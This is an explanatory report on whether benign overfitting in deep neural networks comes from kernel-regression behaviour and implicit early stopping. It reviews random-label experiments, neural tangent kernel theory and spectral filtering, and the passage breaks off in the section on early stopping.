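# Is benign overfitting in deep neural networks explained by kernel regression with early stopping?

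## What is benign overfitting, and what would it mean to explain it by early stopping?

Benign overfitting is when a machine learning model fits every label in its training data, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new data. Large neural networks often do this. It is puzzling because statisticians had long treated a perfect fit to noisy data as a sign of a bad model. One textbook, quoted in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019), calls such fits "unlikely to predict future data well at all". That paper introduced the term and was motivated by deep learning, though it studied a much simpler model than a neural network.

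This report examines one of several explanations researchers have offered, that the networks predicted well because their training ended before they had fully absorbed the noise. This would make benign overfitting less surprising than it seems. Ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum is called early stopping, and statisticians have used it for decades to keep models from fitting noise. Whether it explains benign overfitting depends a good deal on what "fully absorbed" and "predicted well" mean.

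### Training error, test error and label noise

Supervised learning starts from n training examples, each consisting of an input x, such as an image, and a label y. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. The training error is the model's error on those n examples. The test error, or risk, is its expected error on new examples from the same source. An over-parameterised model has more adjustable parameters than training examples, so it can often match any set of training labels. For example, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that some two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs that have d coordinates each.

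Label noise is the part of the labels that nobody could predict from the inputs. Suppose a clerk labels 10,000 photographs as cats or dogs and, at random, writes down the wrong animal one time in ten. A perfect judge would disagree with the clerk on 10% of new photographs. No classifier can do better, so the Bayes risk is 10%. Suppose an over-parameterised network then fits all 10,000 labels, including the roughly 1,000 wrong ones, so that its training error is zero. If its predictions differ from the clerk's labels on 14% of new photographs, its excess risk (test error minus Bayes risk) is 4 percentage points.

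Some experimenters score their models against the correct labels instead of the clerk's labels. The same network then misclassifies 5% of new photographs, and the Bayes risk is zero. Two published error rates are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same kind of label.

When labels are noisy, a perfect training score doesn't indicate how well a model will predict new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that if the Bayes risk is q, a model with zero training error has a test error of at least q, so the gap between them is at least q however much data one collects. Classical learning theory explains good prediction by bounding that gap, so it does little to explain why a model that fits noisy labels perfectly can still predict well.

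For regression, where the labels are numbers, the usual measure of risk is the mean squared error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[(f(x) - y)^2]$. Write each label as $y = f^*(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f^*$ is the best possible predictor and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[(f(x) - f^*(x))^2] + \sigma^2,$$

because the cross term averages to zero. The Bayes risk is $\sigma^2$, and the excess risk is the average squared distance between the model and $f^*$.

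"New data" has to mean new inputs, not just new labels for the training inputs. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) shows that if the test reuses the training inputs with fresh labels, every model that memorised the old labels has a squared error of exactly $2\sigma^2$, with one $\sigma^2$ from the noise it memorised and one from the noise in the fresh label. On new inputs, a model that memorised the labels can have a lower error, because it can follow $f^*$ almost everywhere and leave it only on a narrow spike around each noisy training point, where new inputs rarely land.

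### The random-label experiments

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues made the puzzle hard to ignore. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, using either the real labels or random labels for every image. No feature of an image predicts a random label, yet with the same training settings the networks fitted the random labels perfectly or nearly so, and training took longer only by a small constant factor.

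| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional, reduced version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional, reduced version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks reached 100% training accuracy on the real labels. The runs in the table used no regularisers, which are methods, such as penalising large weights, that keep a model from fitting its data too closely. The accuracies in the last column are at chance level, since guessing among ten classes gives 10%. The Inception network has about 33 parameters per training image. After training on real labels, it classified 85.75% of new images correctly. An inability to memorise cannot explain this, because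 the same network, trained the same way, memorised 50,000 random labels.

The result also held at a larger scale on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels, though Zhang and colleagues had not tuned it to do so.

Neither condition is quite benign overfitting, because purely random labels contain no signal and the real labels had no added noise. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 label by a random class with probability p and varied p from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the corrupted training set perfectly at every level, while their test error climbed steadily towards 90%, the error of random guessing. Bartlett and colleagues cite this experiment as their motivation and describe the networks' performance under heavy noise as "respectable", which is weaker than "optimal".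 A steady rise in test error is far from a collapse in performance, but it does not show that the noise did no lasting harm.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) introduced terms for that difference. They apply not to a single trained network but to a learning procedure, which is a rule that turns a training set of any size into a model. Let $R_n$ be the procedure's expected test error after training on n examples, let $R^*$ be the Bayes risk, and assume that the labels contain some noise. The terms classify procedures by the limit of $R_n$ as n goes to infinity.

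| | Regression (squared error) | Classification with K equally common classes | The clerk's cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | $R_n \to R^*$ | $R_n \to R^*$ | 10% |
| Tempered | limit above $R^*$ but finite | limit strictly between $R^*$ and $1 - 1/K$ | between 10% and 50% |
| Catastrophic | $R_n \to \infty$ | $R_n \to 1 - 1/K$ | 50% |

The value $1 - 1/K$ is the error of a uniformly random guess. Regression error has no such ceiling, so its worst case is infinite. A limit might also fail to exist, but Mallinar and colleagues know of no reasonable method for which this happens.

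The simplest tempered method is the nearest-neighbour rule, which memorises its training set and gives each new input the label of the closest training input. Once the clerk has labelled enough photographs, the closest one to any new cat will nearly always show a cat, but its label is wrong one time in ten, and so is the label that the clerk will give the new photograph. The two labels disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. More data will not lower that figure, because the rule copies the noise in its training labels without amplifying it or averaging it away. The excess risk therefore stays at 8 points. In regression the same rule ends with an excess risk of $\sigma^2$. Kernel regression, the method at the centre of the early-stopping explanation, can fall into any of the three classes, depending on the kernel and on whether anything limits how closely it fits the training data.

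The definitions concern the limit as the training set grows, so no single experiment can settle which class a network belongs to. The 14% test error in the example might fall to 10% with more data, or it might level off at 14%. To find out, one has to repeat the training on larger and larger sets and track the test error, which Zhang and colleagues did not set out to do.

"Benign overfitting" is the common name, but not everyone accepts it. Curth argues that "overfitting" implies harm, both in dictionaries and in older statistics, so by definition it cannot be benign. She prefers "benign interpolation", where interpolation means only that the model fits the training data exactly, and Sterkenburg and colleagues follow her. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) had already chosen a similar phrase in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin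 (2021), in *Deep learning*, defend the literal sense of overfitting, which is fitting the data better than one should expect to, and leave it to experiment to determine whether prediction then suffers. The dispute is about words, but Curth has a point that this literature uses "overfitting" loosely, and the looseness has consequences.

### Two pairs of ideas that are easy to confuse

A network can classify every training example correctly while its training loss is still well above zero. Classification depends only on which side of a boundary the output falls on, while the loss depends on how far the output is from the label. If the label is coded as +1 and the network outputs 0.2, the sign is right, so the classification error is zero, but the squared loss is 0.64. The same can happen with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability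 that the network assigns to the given label. In a two-class problem, a probability of 0.6 is enough for a correct classification but leaves a loss of about 0.51. Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, since that would take infinitely large outputs, so with this loss a network can only approach interpolation.

Training can continue for a long time between zero classification error and zero loss. Papyan and colleagues (2020) call the stretch after zero classification error the terminal phase of training in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, and they describe training through it towards zero loss as standard practice. When the labels are noisy, a useful marker is the memorisation error, the share of randomly labelled training examples whose assigned labels the model does not yet predict. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) point out in *When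 is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* that zero loss is a stronger condition than zero memorisation error.

Published descriptions do not always distinguish zero training loss from nearly zero training loss. Zhang and colleagues write that AlexNet and the fully connected networks "all converge to zero loss" on CIFAR-10, yet they list AlexNet at 99.82% training accuracy on random labels. If its loss were exactly zero, its training accuracy would be 100%. Bartlett and colleagues write "essentially zero" when describing the same experiments. The early-stopping explanation depends partly on how small the loss actually was.

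The other confusion is over whether to compare a fully trained network with the Bayes optimum or with the same network at its best point during training. Definitions of benign overfitting normally use the optimum. For example, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) requires a model that fits noisy labels to perform nearly as well as the best linear predictor. But in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen and colleagues (2022) use the network's best point during training. They trained residual networks, a common type of deep convolutional network, on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They called the overfitting benign on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, because on ImageNet the best model appeared in the middle of training.

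Whether overfitting is benign and whether stopping early would help are separate questions. A network's test error on the clerk's photographs might fall throughout training and end at 18%, however many photographs it trains on. Stopping early would never help, but the overfitting is tempered. Another network's error might reach 10.5% midway and rise to 11% by the end, with both figures approaching 10% as the training set grows. This overfitting is benign, but stopping early would still be slightly better at every size. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also point out that knowing an interpolating model predicts well doesn't tell us whether it predicts better than it did earlier in training.

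Zhang and colleagues also compared the best test accuracy reached during training with the accuracy at the end. On ImageNet with the original labels and no regularisers, test accuracy peaked at 63.16% and ended at 59.80%. With a penalty on large weights, it peaked at 72.57% and ended at 67.18%. On CIFAR-10, they saw no potential gain from stopping early.

### The explanation in three premises

Lai, Xu and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (2023), which attributes benign overfitting to "implicitly early stopping". Later that year, *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* extended the explanation to residual networks. The explanation has three premises.

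1. A sufficiently wide neural network trains like kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of fixed similarity functions, or kernels, one centred on each training input. For a very wide network the kernel in question is the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the network's design and hardly changes during training.
2. On noisy data, kernel regression predicts well if training stops at the right time and poorly if training continues until the model reproduces the noise exactly.
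3. The experiments that researchers reported as benign overfitting had in effect stopped early. Training ended at or near the point where the network classified every training example correctly, with the loss still above zero.

If all three hold, there is no paradox. The networks predicted well for the same reason any early-stopped kernel method does, and the noise would have spoiled their predictions if the experimenters had trained them to zero loss. On this account, benign overfitting never took place, because the networks never completely fit the noise.

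The premises need different kinds of evidence. The premise that wide networks follow a kernel combines a mathematical claim about a limit with an empirical claim that real networks are close enough to that limit. How kernel regression responds to noise is a question for theorems, and the answer may change with the kernel and the dimension of the data. The claim about past experiments is partly a matter of record. The explanation depends on this claim most when labels are corrupted, because a network that classifies every wrong label as given has already moved its outputs across the decision boundary at each of those points. Such a network counts as stopped early only if closing the remaining gap between its outputs and the exact labels would greatly change its predictions elsewhere.

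If a wide network is trained on noisy labels until the loss is negligible and its excess risk still shrinks towards zero as the data grow, early stopping cannot be the reason. Either the network was not behaving like kernel regression, or kernel regression can tolerate the noise after all. In the second premise, however, "predict poorly" means only that the excess risk does not vanish. A tempered method, whose excess risk levels off at a moderate value, meets that condition and still classifies most new images correctly. Respectable accuracy after a complete fit to the noise is therefore compatible with the first two premises, and early stopping is not needed to explain it.

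## Does a trained neural network behave like kernel regression?

The first premise of the early-stopping explanation, that a trained network behaves like kernel regression, has been proved for extremely wide networks. With suitable starting weights and small enough steps, these networks make nearly the same predictions as kernel regression throughout training. Networks of ordinary size depart from kernel regression, sometimes by a lot, and the gap tends to widen as training goes on. This is a problem for the explanation because networks usually fit their noisy labels late in training, when the gap tends to be larger.

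### Kernels, eigenvalues and function spaces

A similarity function $k(x, x')$ counts as a kernel only if it gives the same value in either order. It must also be positive definite, which means that for any n different inputs, the n × n matrix of their similarities has only positive eigenvalues. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x - x'\|^2/\theta^2)$, for instance, equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In symbols, the weighted sum that kernel regression uses is

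$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i),$$

so training only has to find the n coefficients $\alpha_i$.

Mercer's theorem splits a continuous kernel on a bounded domain into simpler pieces:

$$k(x, x') = \sum_{j=1}^\infty \lambda_j\, \psi_j(x)\, \psi_j(x').$$

The functions $\psi_j$ are the kernel's eigenfunctions. Each has an average square of 1 over the inputs, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are positive and shrink towards zero. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, give the example $k(x, x') = \min(x, x')$ for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its eigenfunctions are sine waves, $\sqrt{2}\sin((2j-1)\pi x/2)$, with eigenvalues $4/(\pi^2(2j-1)^2)$. The first covers a quarter of a wave between 0 and 1 and has eigenvalue 0.405. The tenth covers 4.75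 waves, and its eigenvalue is 361 times smaller.

A kernel also defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). A function $f = \sum_j c_j \psi_j$ belongs to the space if its squared norm,

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_j \frac{c_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

is finite. Dividing by a tiny eigenvalue makes rapid oscillations expensive, so the functions in the space are fairly smooth. Ridgeless kernel regression picks the function of smallest norm that passes through all the training labels. The eigenvalues also set the pace of training. With plenty of data, gradient flow has covered a fraction of about $1 - e^{-\lambda_j t}$ of the j-th component by time t, so in the sine example the tenth component takes 361 times as long as the first.

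### From gradient descent to a kernel

A kernel appears as soon as one follows a network's outputs during training instead of its weights. Let $f(x; \theta)$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and train it by gradient flow on the squared loss $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (f(x_i;\theta) - y_i)^2$. The weights move according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)\,\big(f(x_i;\theta) - y_i\big).$$

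By the chain rule, the output at any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n K_t(x, x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i) - y_i\big), \qquad K_t(x,x') = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t),\, \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_t)\big\rangle.$$

This equation is exact for a network of any width. When training corrects an error at $x_i$, it also shifts the output at $x$ in proportion to $K_t(x, x_i)$. But $K_t$ changes as the weights change, and the equation then has no general solution.

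Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that the kernel stops changing as the width goes to infinity, and they named the limit the neural tangent kernel. A two-layer network shows why. With m neurons it computes

$$f(x;\theta) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r \cdot x + b_r) + b,$$

where σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the ReLU function. Because of the factor in front, the output's gradient with respect to any one neuron's weights has size of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, and each neuron moves only about that far in the whole of training. The output can still change by an amount of order 1, since m neurons each contribute a change of order $1/m$ and these changes add up. The kernel, however, is an average over the m neurons. At the start it is close to its expected value by the law of large numbers, and if every neuron moves by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, the average barely changes. With 10,000 neurons,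 a typical neuron's weights need to move by only about 0.01.

This argument is circular. The neurons stay close to their starting points only if the training error shrinks quickly, but the error is sure to shrink quickly only if the kernel stays roughly constant, which depends on the neurons staying close to their starting points. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, resolves this circularity with a proof checked in the programming language Lean. Zhu considers the first moment the kernel could have drifted too far. Until then the error falls exponentially, so the neurons move too little to cause such a drift, and it therefore never happens. The theorem covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, but not ReLU, and it concerns how fast the network fits its training labels, not how well it predicts.

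Once the kernel is constant, the equation is easy to solve. Suppose the output starts at zero. Let $K(X,X)$ be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $K(x,X)$ the row of values between x and the training inputs, and $u_t$ the vector of training errors $f_t(X) - y$. Then $du_t/dt = -\frac{1}{n}K(X,X)\,u_t$, so $u_t = -e^{-K(X,X)t/n}\,y$. Putting this back into the equation for $f_t(x)$ and integrating from 0 to t gives

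$$f_t(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-K(X,X)t/n}\right)y.$$

As $t$ goes to infinity, the exponential vanishes, which leaves the ridgeless solution $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y$. Early stopping instead uses $f_t$ at a finite $t$, when the training loss is still above zero.

### A calculation with two training points

Lai and colleagues give an explicit NTK for the two-layer network above. When each input is a single number, it is

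$$K(x,x') = \frac{2}{\pi}(\pi - \psi)(xx'+1) + \frac{|x-x'|}{\pi} + 1, \qquad \cos\psi = \frac{xx'+1}{\sqrt{(x^2+1)(x'^2+1)}}.$$

Suppose that the training inputs are −1 and 1, with labels 0 and 2. The kernel matrix is

$$K(X,X) = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1.64 \\ 1.64 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 6.64, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 3.36. The first corresponds to the average of the two labels and the second to the difference between them. Dividing by n = 2 gives learning rates of 3.32 and 1.68, so

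$$f_t(\pm 1) = \left(1 - e^{-3.32t}\right) \pm \left(1 - e^{-1.68t}\right).$$

A new input at 0 has kernel value 2.82 with both training points, which gives $f_t(0) = 0.85\,(1 - e^{-3.32t})$.

| Time t | Output at −1 (label 0) | Output at 1 (label 2) | Prediction at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.78 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1.96 | 0.85 |
| ∞ | 0 | 2 | 0.85 |

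The output at −1 starts at its label and then moves away from it for a while, because raising the output at 1 also raises it at −1. By t = 1 the network has learned 96% of the average of the two labels but only 81% of the difference between them. If both labels were noisy measurements of a true value of 1, the difference would be pure noise, which the network learns more slowly than the average.

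### How wide does the network have to be?

Earlier proofs that a wide network follows this formula treated one fixed input at a time. That isn't enough for statements about test error, which averages over all inputs, because the network might still stray from the kernel somewhere at every width. Lai and colleagues closed this gap for two-layer ReLU networks. For any training set and any tolerance ε > 0, if the network is wide enough, then

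$$\sup_{t\ge 0}\ \sup_{x}\ \left|f_t^{\text{network}}(x) - f_t^{\text{NTK}}(x)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

over a bounded set of inputs, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. The excess risks of the two methods then agree at every time as well. The early-stopping explanation needs all times, since it makes one claim about networks that stop and another about networks that train to the end. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions*, proved the same kind of result for deeper fully connected networks, and *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* did so for residual ones.

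The theorems assume squared loss, gradient flow and a network that starts as two mirrored halves, which cancel so that its output is zero before training. Practitioners rarely start networks this way. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a result by Chen and colleagues (2024) for very wide networks with ordinary random starting weights. The random function that such a network computes before training leaves a lasting error, so the excess risk shrinks no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ for n training examples and inputs with d coordinates, however smooth the target. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, and at that rate doubling the data would cut the excess risk by less than 0.1%. Real networks improve far faster. Images don't fill all 3,072 dimensions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that something other than the NTK limit is involved.

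The width $m$ is the larger obstacle. Lai and colleagues require only that it be "sufficiently large". Li, Yu and colleagues show that a width polynomial in the number of examples, the size of the labels and $1/\lambda_0$ is enough, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. For inputs on an interval, Lai and colleagues find that $\lambda_0$ is proportional to the smallest distance between two training inputs, so a single pair of near-duplicates can greatly increase the required width. Beyond that width, the bound on the difference between network and kernel shrinks only like $m^{-1/12}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the bound takes about 4,096 times as many neurons.

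Zhu calculated the width that the proof requires for a two-layer tanh network. With 16 training points in 8 dimensions, it requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons. With 32 points in 16 dimensions, it requires up to 5.5 × 10¹⁶. The proof uses nearly all of that width to keep the kernel from changing during training, since a few hundred million neurons are enough to bring the kernel close to its limit at the start. These widths are sufficient, not necessary, and a much narrower network might follow its kernel just as well. But no theorem of this kind covers any network trained on CIFAR-10, so the first premise has to rest on experiments for those networks.

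### The eigenvalues of the NTK

If a network does follow its NTK, the kernel's spectrum determines most of what happens next. Lai and colleagues proved that on the interval from 0 to 1 the eigenvalues fall like $j^{-2}$, which is the rate in the sine example. For inputs in d dimensions, Li, Yu and colleagues obtained

$$\lambda_i \asymp i^{-(d+1)/d},$$

where the sign ≍ means "equal up to constant factors". Earlier proofs had needed inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. This one allows any reasonably regular density that dies away fast enough, including any bounded density on a bounded region.

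The exponent is 2 in one dimension, 1.5 in two and 1.1 in ten, and it approaches 1 as the dimension grows. In the kernel regime, extra layers change the constants but not the rate at which the eigenvalues decay. A fully connected ReLU network with ten hidden layers has an NTK with the same exponent as one with two, and residual networks follow the same rule on the sphere. Many practitioners would find this lack of dependence on depth hard to reconcile with their experience of deep networks. The formula assumes d stays fixed while i grows, so for images it describes eigenvalues too far down the spectrum for any realistic dataset to resolve.

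### How real networks compare with their kernels

In the classic comparison, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and computed the predictions of the corresponding infinite-width kernels. The kernels outperformed the fully connected networks, which had three layers of 2,048 neurons. These networks matched the kernels only when Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks with different starting weights. This suggests that a single network differed from its kernel mainly because of random variation from its starting weights, which moderately supports the first premise.

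However, convolutional networks that averaged their features over the whole image before the final layer, as many modern designs do, beat their kernels. Lee and colleagues also trained a linearised version of such a network, which keeps its starting kernel throughout training. After more than ten million steps it had still not reached 90% accuracy on the training set, and it classified only about 70% of new images correctly, worse than the ordinary network. They also found that a large learning rate or a penalty on large weights, both common in practice, makes even wide networks behave differently from their kernels.

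Recent work has mostly confirmed this gap. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) cites several studies that found considerable deviations from the infinite-width predictions, and develops corrections in powers of one over the width. Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) report the starkest numbers in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*. They trained a network to predict the temperature at which a compound becomes superconducting, using only the elements it contains, and then ran kernel regression with the network's NTK from before and after training.

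| Method | Average error in predicted temperature |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 2.11 K |
| Kernel regression, NTK after training | 2.24 K |
| Kernel regression, NTK before training | 21.7 K |

The average transition temperature in the data is 17.5 K, so always predicting 0 K would have been more accurate than regression with the initial kernel. The way the regression was set up may partly explain this poor result, but a tenfold gap still makes it unlikely that this network was doing regression with its initial kernel.

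Another approach is to measure how much the kernel changes during training. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks of many widths on small sets of images and tracked the trace of the NTK, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The relative change in the trace during training fell roughly as the width to the power −0.8 in three-layer networks and −0.7 in four-layer ones, so making a network ten times wider reduces the change by a factor of about five or six. They place the start of kernel-like behaviour at a width of about 500 on the simple datasets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and about 1,000 on CIFAR-10. These widths are common in practice and many orders of magnitude below what the proofs require. Feed-forward layers in large language models are more than ten times wider, but Nikolaou and colleagues warn that the thresholds may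 not carry over to other designs or to large datasets.

This is the best evidence for the first premise at practical scale, but it has limits. The fully connected network in Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments had 512 neurons per layer, which is below the CIFAR-10 threshold, and its training set was large. The trace is also a crude measure, because it changes even if the whole kernel only grows by a common factor. In that case, a network trained on squared loss would follow the same path faster, and the closed form would still hold with time rescaled. The closed form fails when the kernel changes shape. Nikolaou and colleagues did observe such a change, as the number of directions that dominate the kernel shrank over much of training.

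They also compared the kernel at the start with the kernel at the point of lowest test loss, and they say the method still needs testing closer to interpolation, which is the stage that matters for benign overfitting. *Position* (2026), an essay on research methods, reports that a network's early training usually tracks the frozen-kernel version closely, more so in wider networks, and that the agreement fades as the features change. A network might therefore follow its NTK while it learns the broad signal but no longer do so by the time it memorises wrong labels.

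Whether an infinitely wide network follows a fixed kernel depends on how one scales its weights and learning rates. If the factor in front of the sum is $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$, each neuron has to move a substantial distance to change the output, and the network keeps learning features however wide it is. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) contrasts the "lazy" limit with this mean-field regime and with μP, a scheme that extends it to deeper networks.

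### Tasks where feature learning needs less data

A fixed kernel is determined by the network's design and starting weights, before training uses any labels. The NTK framework therefore "cannot capture feature learning", as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) puts it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), NTK theory explains why wide networks can fit their training sets and what controls how fast they do so, but does not fully explain how practical networks form representations. For some tasks, theorists have proved that being unable to learn features makes the kernel perform much worse.

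Li, Zhang and colleagues review the main result, by Ghorbani and colleagues (2021). Suppose that the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions and that the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, as the NTK of a fully connected network does on a sphere. If the number of examples grows like $d^\gamma$, where γ is not a whole number, kernel regression learns the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most γ and essentially nothing else. No other choice of the coefficients $\alpha_i$ does better. As a rough guide, with d = 100, kernel regression needs more than 10,000 examples to learn quadratic structure and more than a million to learn cubic structure.

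A network can get past this barrier when the target depends on the input only through its position along one unknown direction β. Ba and colleagues (2022) studied such targets, which have the form $f^*(x) = \sigma^*(\langle x, \beta\rangle)$. They took a single gradient step on the first layer of a two-layer network, then fitted the output layer by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The number of examples was only proportional to d, so a fixed kernel could learn no more than the linear part of the target. After one sufficiently large step, the network beat that limit for some choices of σ*. The first gradient is nearly a rank-one matrix that points roughly along β, so the step turns all the neurons partly towards β, which a kernel that treats every direction alike cannot do.

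Networks don't always have this advantage. When the target suits the kernel, regression with a fixed kernel and the right amount of regularisation achieves the minimax rate, so a network can't improve on the worst-case rate. But the minimax rate describes the hardest function in a class, and a network can do much better on a particular function with the right hidden structure. Image recognition plausibly has a lot of such structure, though nobody has proved a comparable gap between networks and kernels for photographs.

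### Could the network be doing kernel regression with a learned kernel?

A natural defense of the first premise is that training may first build a good kernel, after which the network behaves like kernel regression with that kernel. The equation for $df_t(x)/dt$ allows for this because it holds exactly at every width if $K_t$ can change. The superconductor results also fit this view, since regression with the trained NTK came within 0.13 K of the network.

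Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, develop the idea. Let $K_T$ be the NTK at the end of training and consider the predictor

$$\hat{y}(x) = \tfrac{1}{n}K_T(x,X)\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K_T(X,X) + zI\right)^{-1}y,$$

where z > 0 is a penalty that keeps it from fitting the labels exactly. They cite five earlier studies in which this predictor often matched or beat the network that the kernel came from. In their own simulations, with 1,000 examples in ten dimensions and a network of 64 neurons, it won every time. Adding the network's own output back in made the predictions worse. They also show that if the kernel has settled by some point in training, everything the network learns afterwards is, to a good approximation, kernel regression on its remaining errors.

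A learned kernel seems to do better because it aligns with the target function. Li, Zhang and colleagues illustrated this by estimating $\sin(2\pi x)$ with two kernels whose eigenvalues both fall like $j^{-2}$. The first is $\min(x, x')$, and the second has $\sin(2\pi x)$ as an eigenfunction. With the best regularisation, the error falls like $n^{-0.75}$ for the first and $n^{-1}$ for the second. They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the leading directions of the networks' features accounted for a larger share of the labels as training went on.

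So the learned-kernel view has decent empirical support, but using it to defend the early-stopping explanation gives up most of what made the first premise useful. The NTK of a wide network and its eigenvalues are known before training begins, so one can predict when to stop and what happens if one doesn't. A learned kernel is available only once training has finished, and its spectrum can be very different from $i^{-(d+1)/d}$. Kaplan and colleagues found that fewer than ten eigenvalues dominated their trained kernel.

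The learned kernel also depends on the labels, including the wrong ones. With a fixed kernel, $f_t$ is a linear function of y, so the prediction is the sum of a signal term and a noise term that can be studied separately. If the noise also affects the kernel, the prediction can't be split this way, and the standard theorems about stopping and interpolation don't apply.

The kernel predictors in these comparisons used the penalty z, so they did not fit their training labels exactly. A network that has fitted every noisy label therefore differs from them, at least at the training points, even if its test error is the same. The match in test error shows that the trained kernel contains most of what the network has learned about the task, but it does not show whether ridgeless regression with that kernel would predict well.

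## What does early stopping do in kernel regression?

Early stopping lets kernel regression fit the strong components of the training labels while leaving out most of the noise. If training stops at the right time, the error shrinks with more data as fast as any method can guarantee in the worst case, and sufficiently wide networks match this rate. This establishes the favourable half of the second premise, at least for targets that suit the kernel. But the right time to stop comes long before the model has fitted the noisy labels, so the theorems describe an earlier stage of training than the experiments that need explaining.

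### Strong components first

In terms of the eigenvalues $s_j$ and eigenvectors $u_j$ of $K(X,X)/n$, the closed form for kernel gradient flow becomes, on the training inputs,

$$f_t(X) = \sum_{j=1}^n \left(1 - e^{-s_j t}\right)(u_j \cdot y)\,u_j.$$

Each $u_j$ is a pattern of values across the training set. For a pattern with eigenvalue $s$, the spectral filter of early stopping is the factor $1 - e^{-st}$. At $t = 10$, this factor is almost exactly 1 for an eigenvalue of 1, 0.63 for 0.1, and 0.10 for 0.01.

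The filter acts on signal and noise alike. Stopping helps because the noise has the same expected size in every pattern, whereas a smooth target lies mostly in the patterns with large eigenvalues. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, split the error of each component into two parts. If the signal in a component has squared size $c^2$, the expected squared error of that component on the training inputs, measured against the noise-free target, is

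$$c^2 e^{-2st} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - e^{-st}\right)^2.$$

The first part is the squared bias, which comes from signal the model has not yet learned. The second is the variance, which comes from noise it has already learned. Suppose the three components have signals of squared size 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.04.

| Eigenvalue | Fraction learned by t = 10 | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 10 | Error at t = ∞ |
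|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 1 | 0.0400 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.0295 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0085 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 1.11 | 0.078 | 0.12 |

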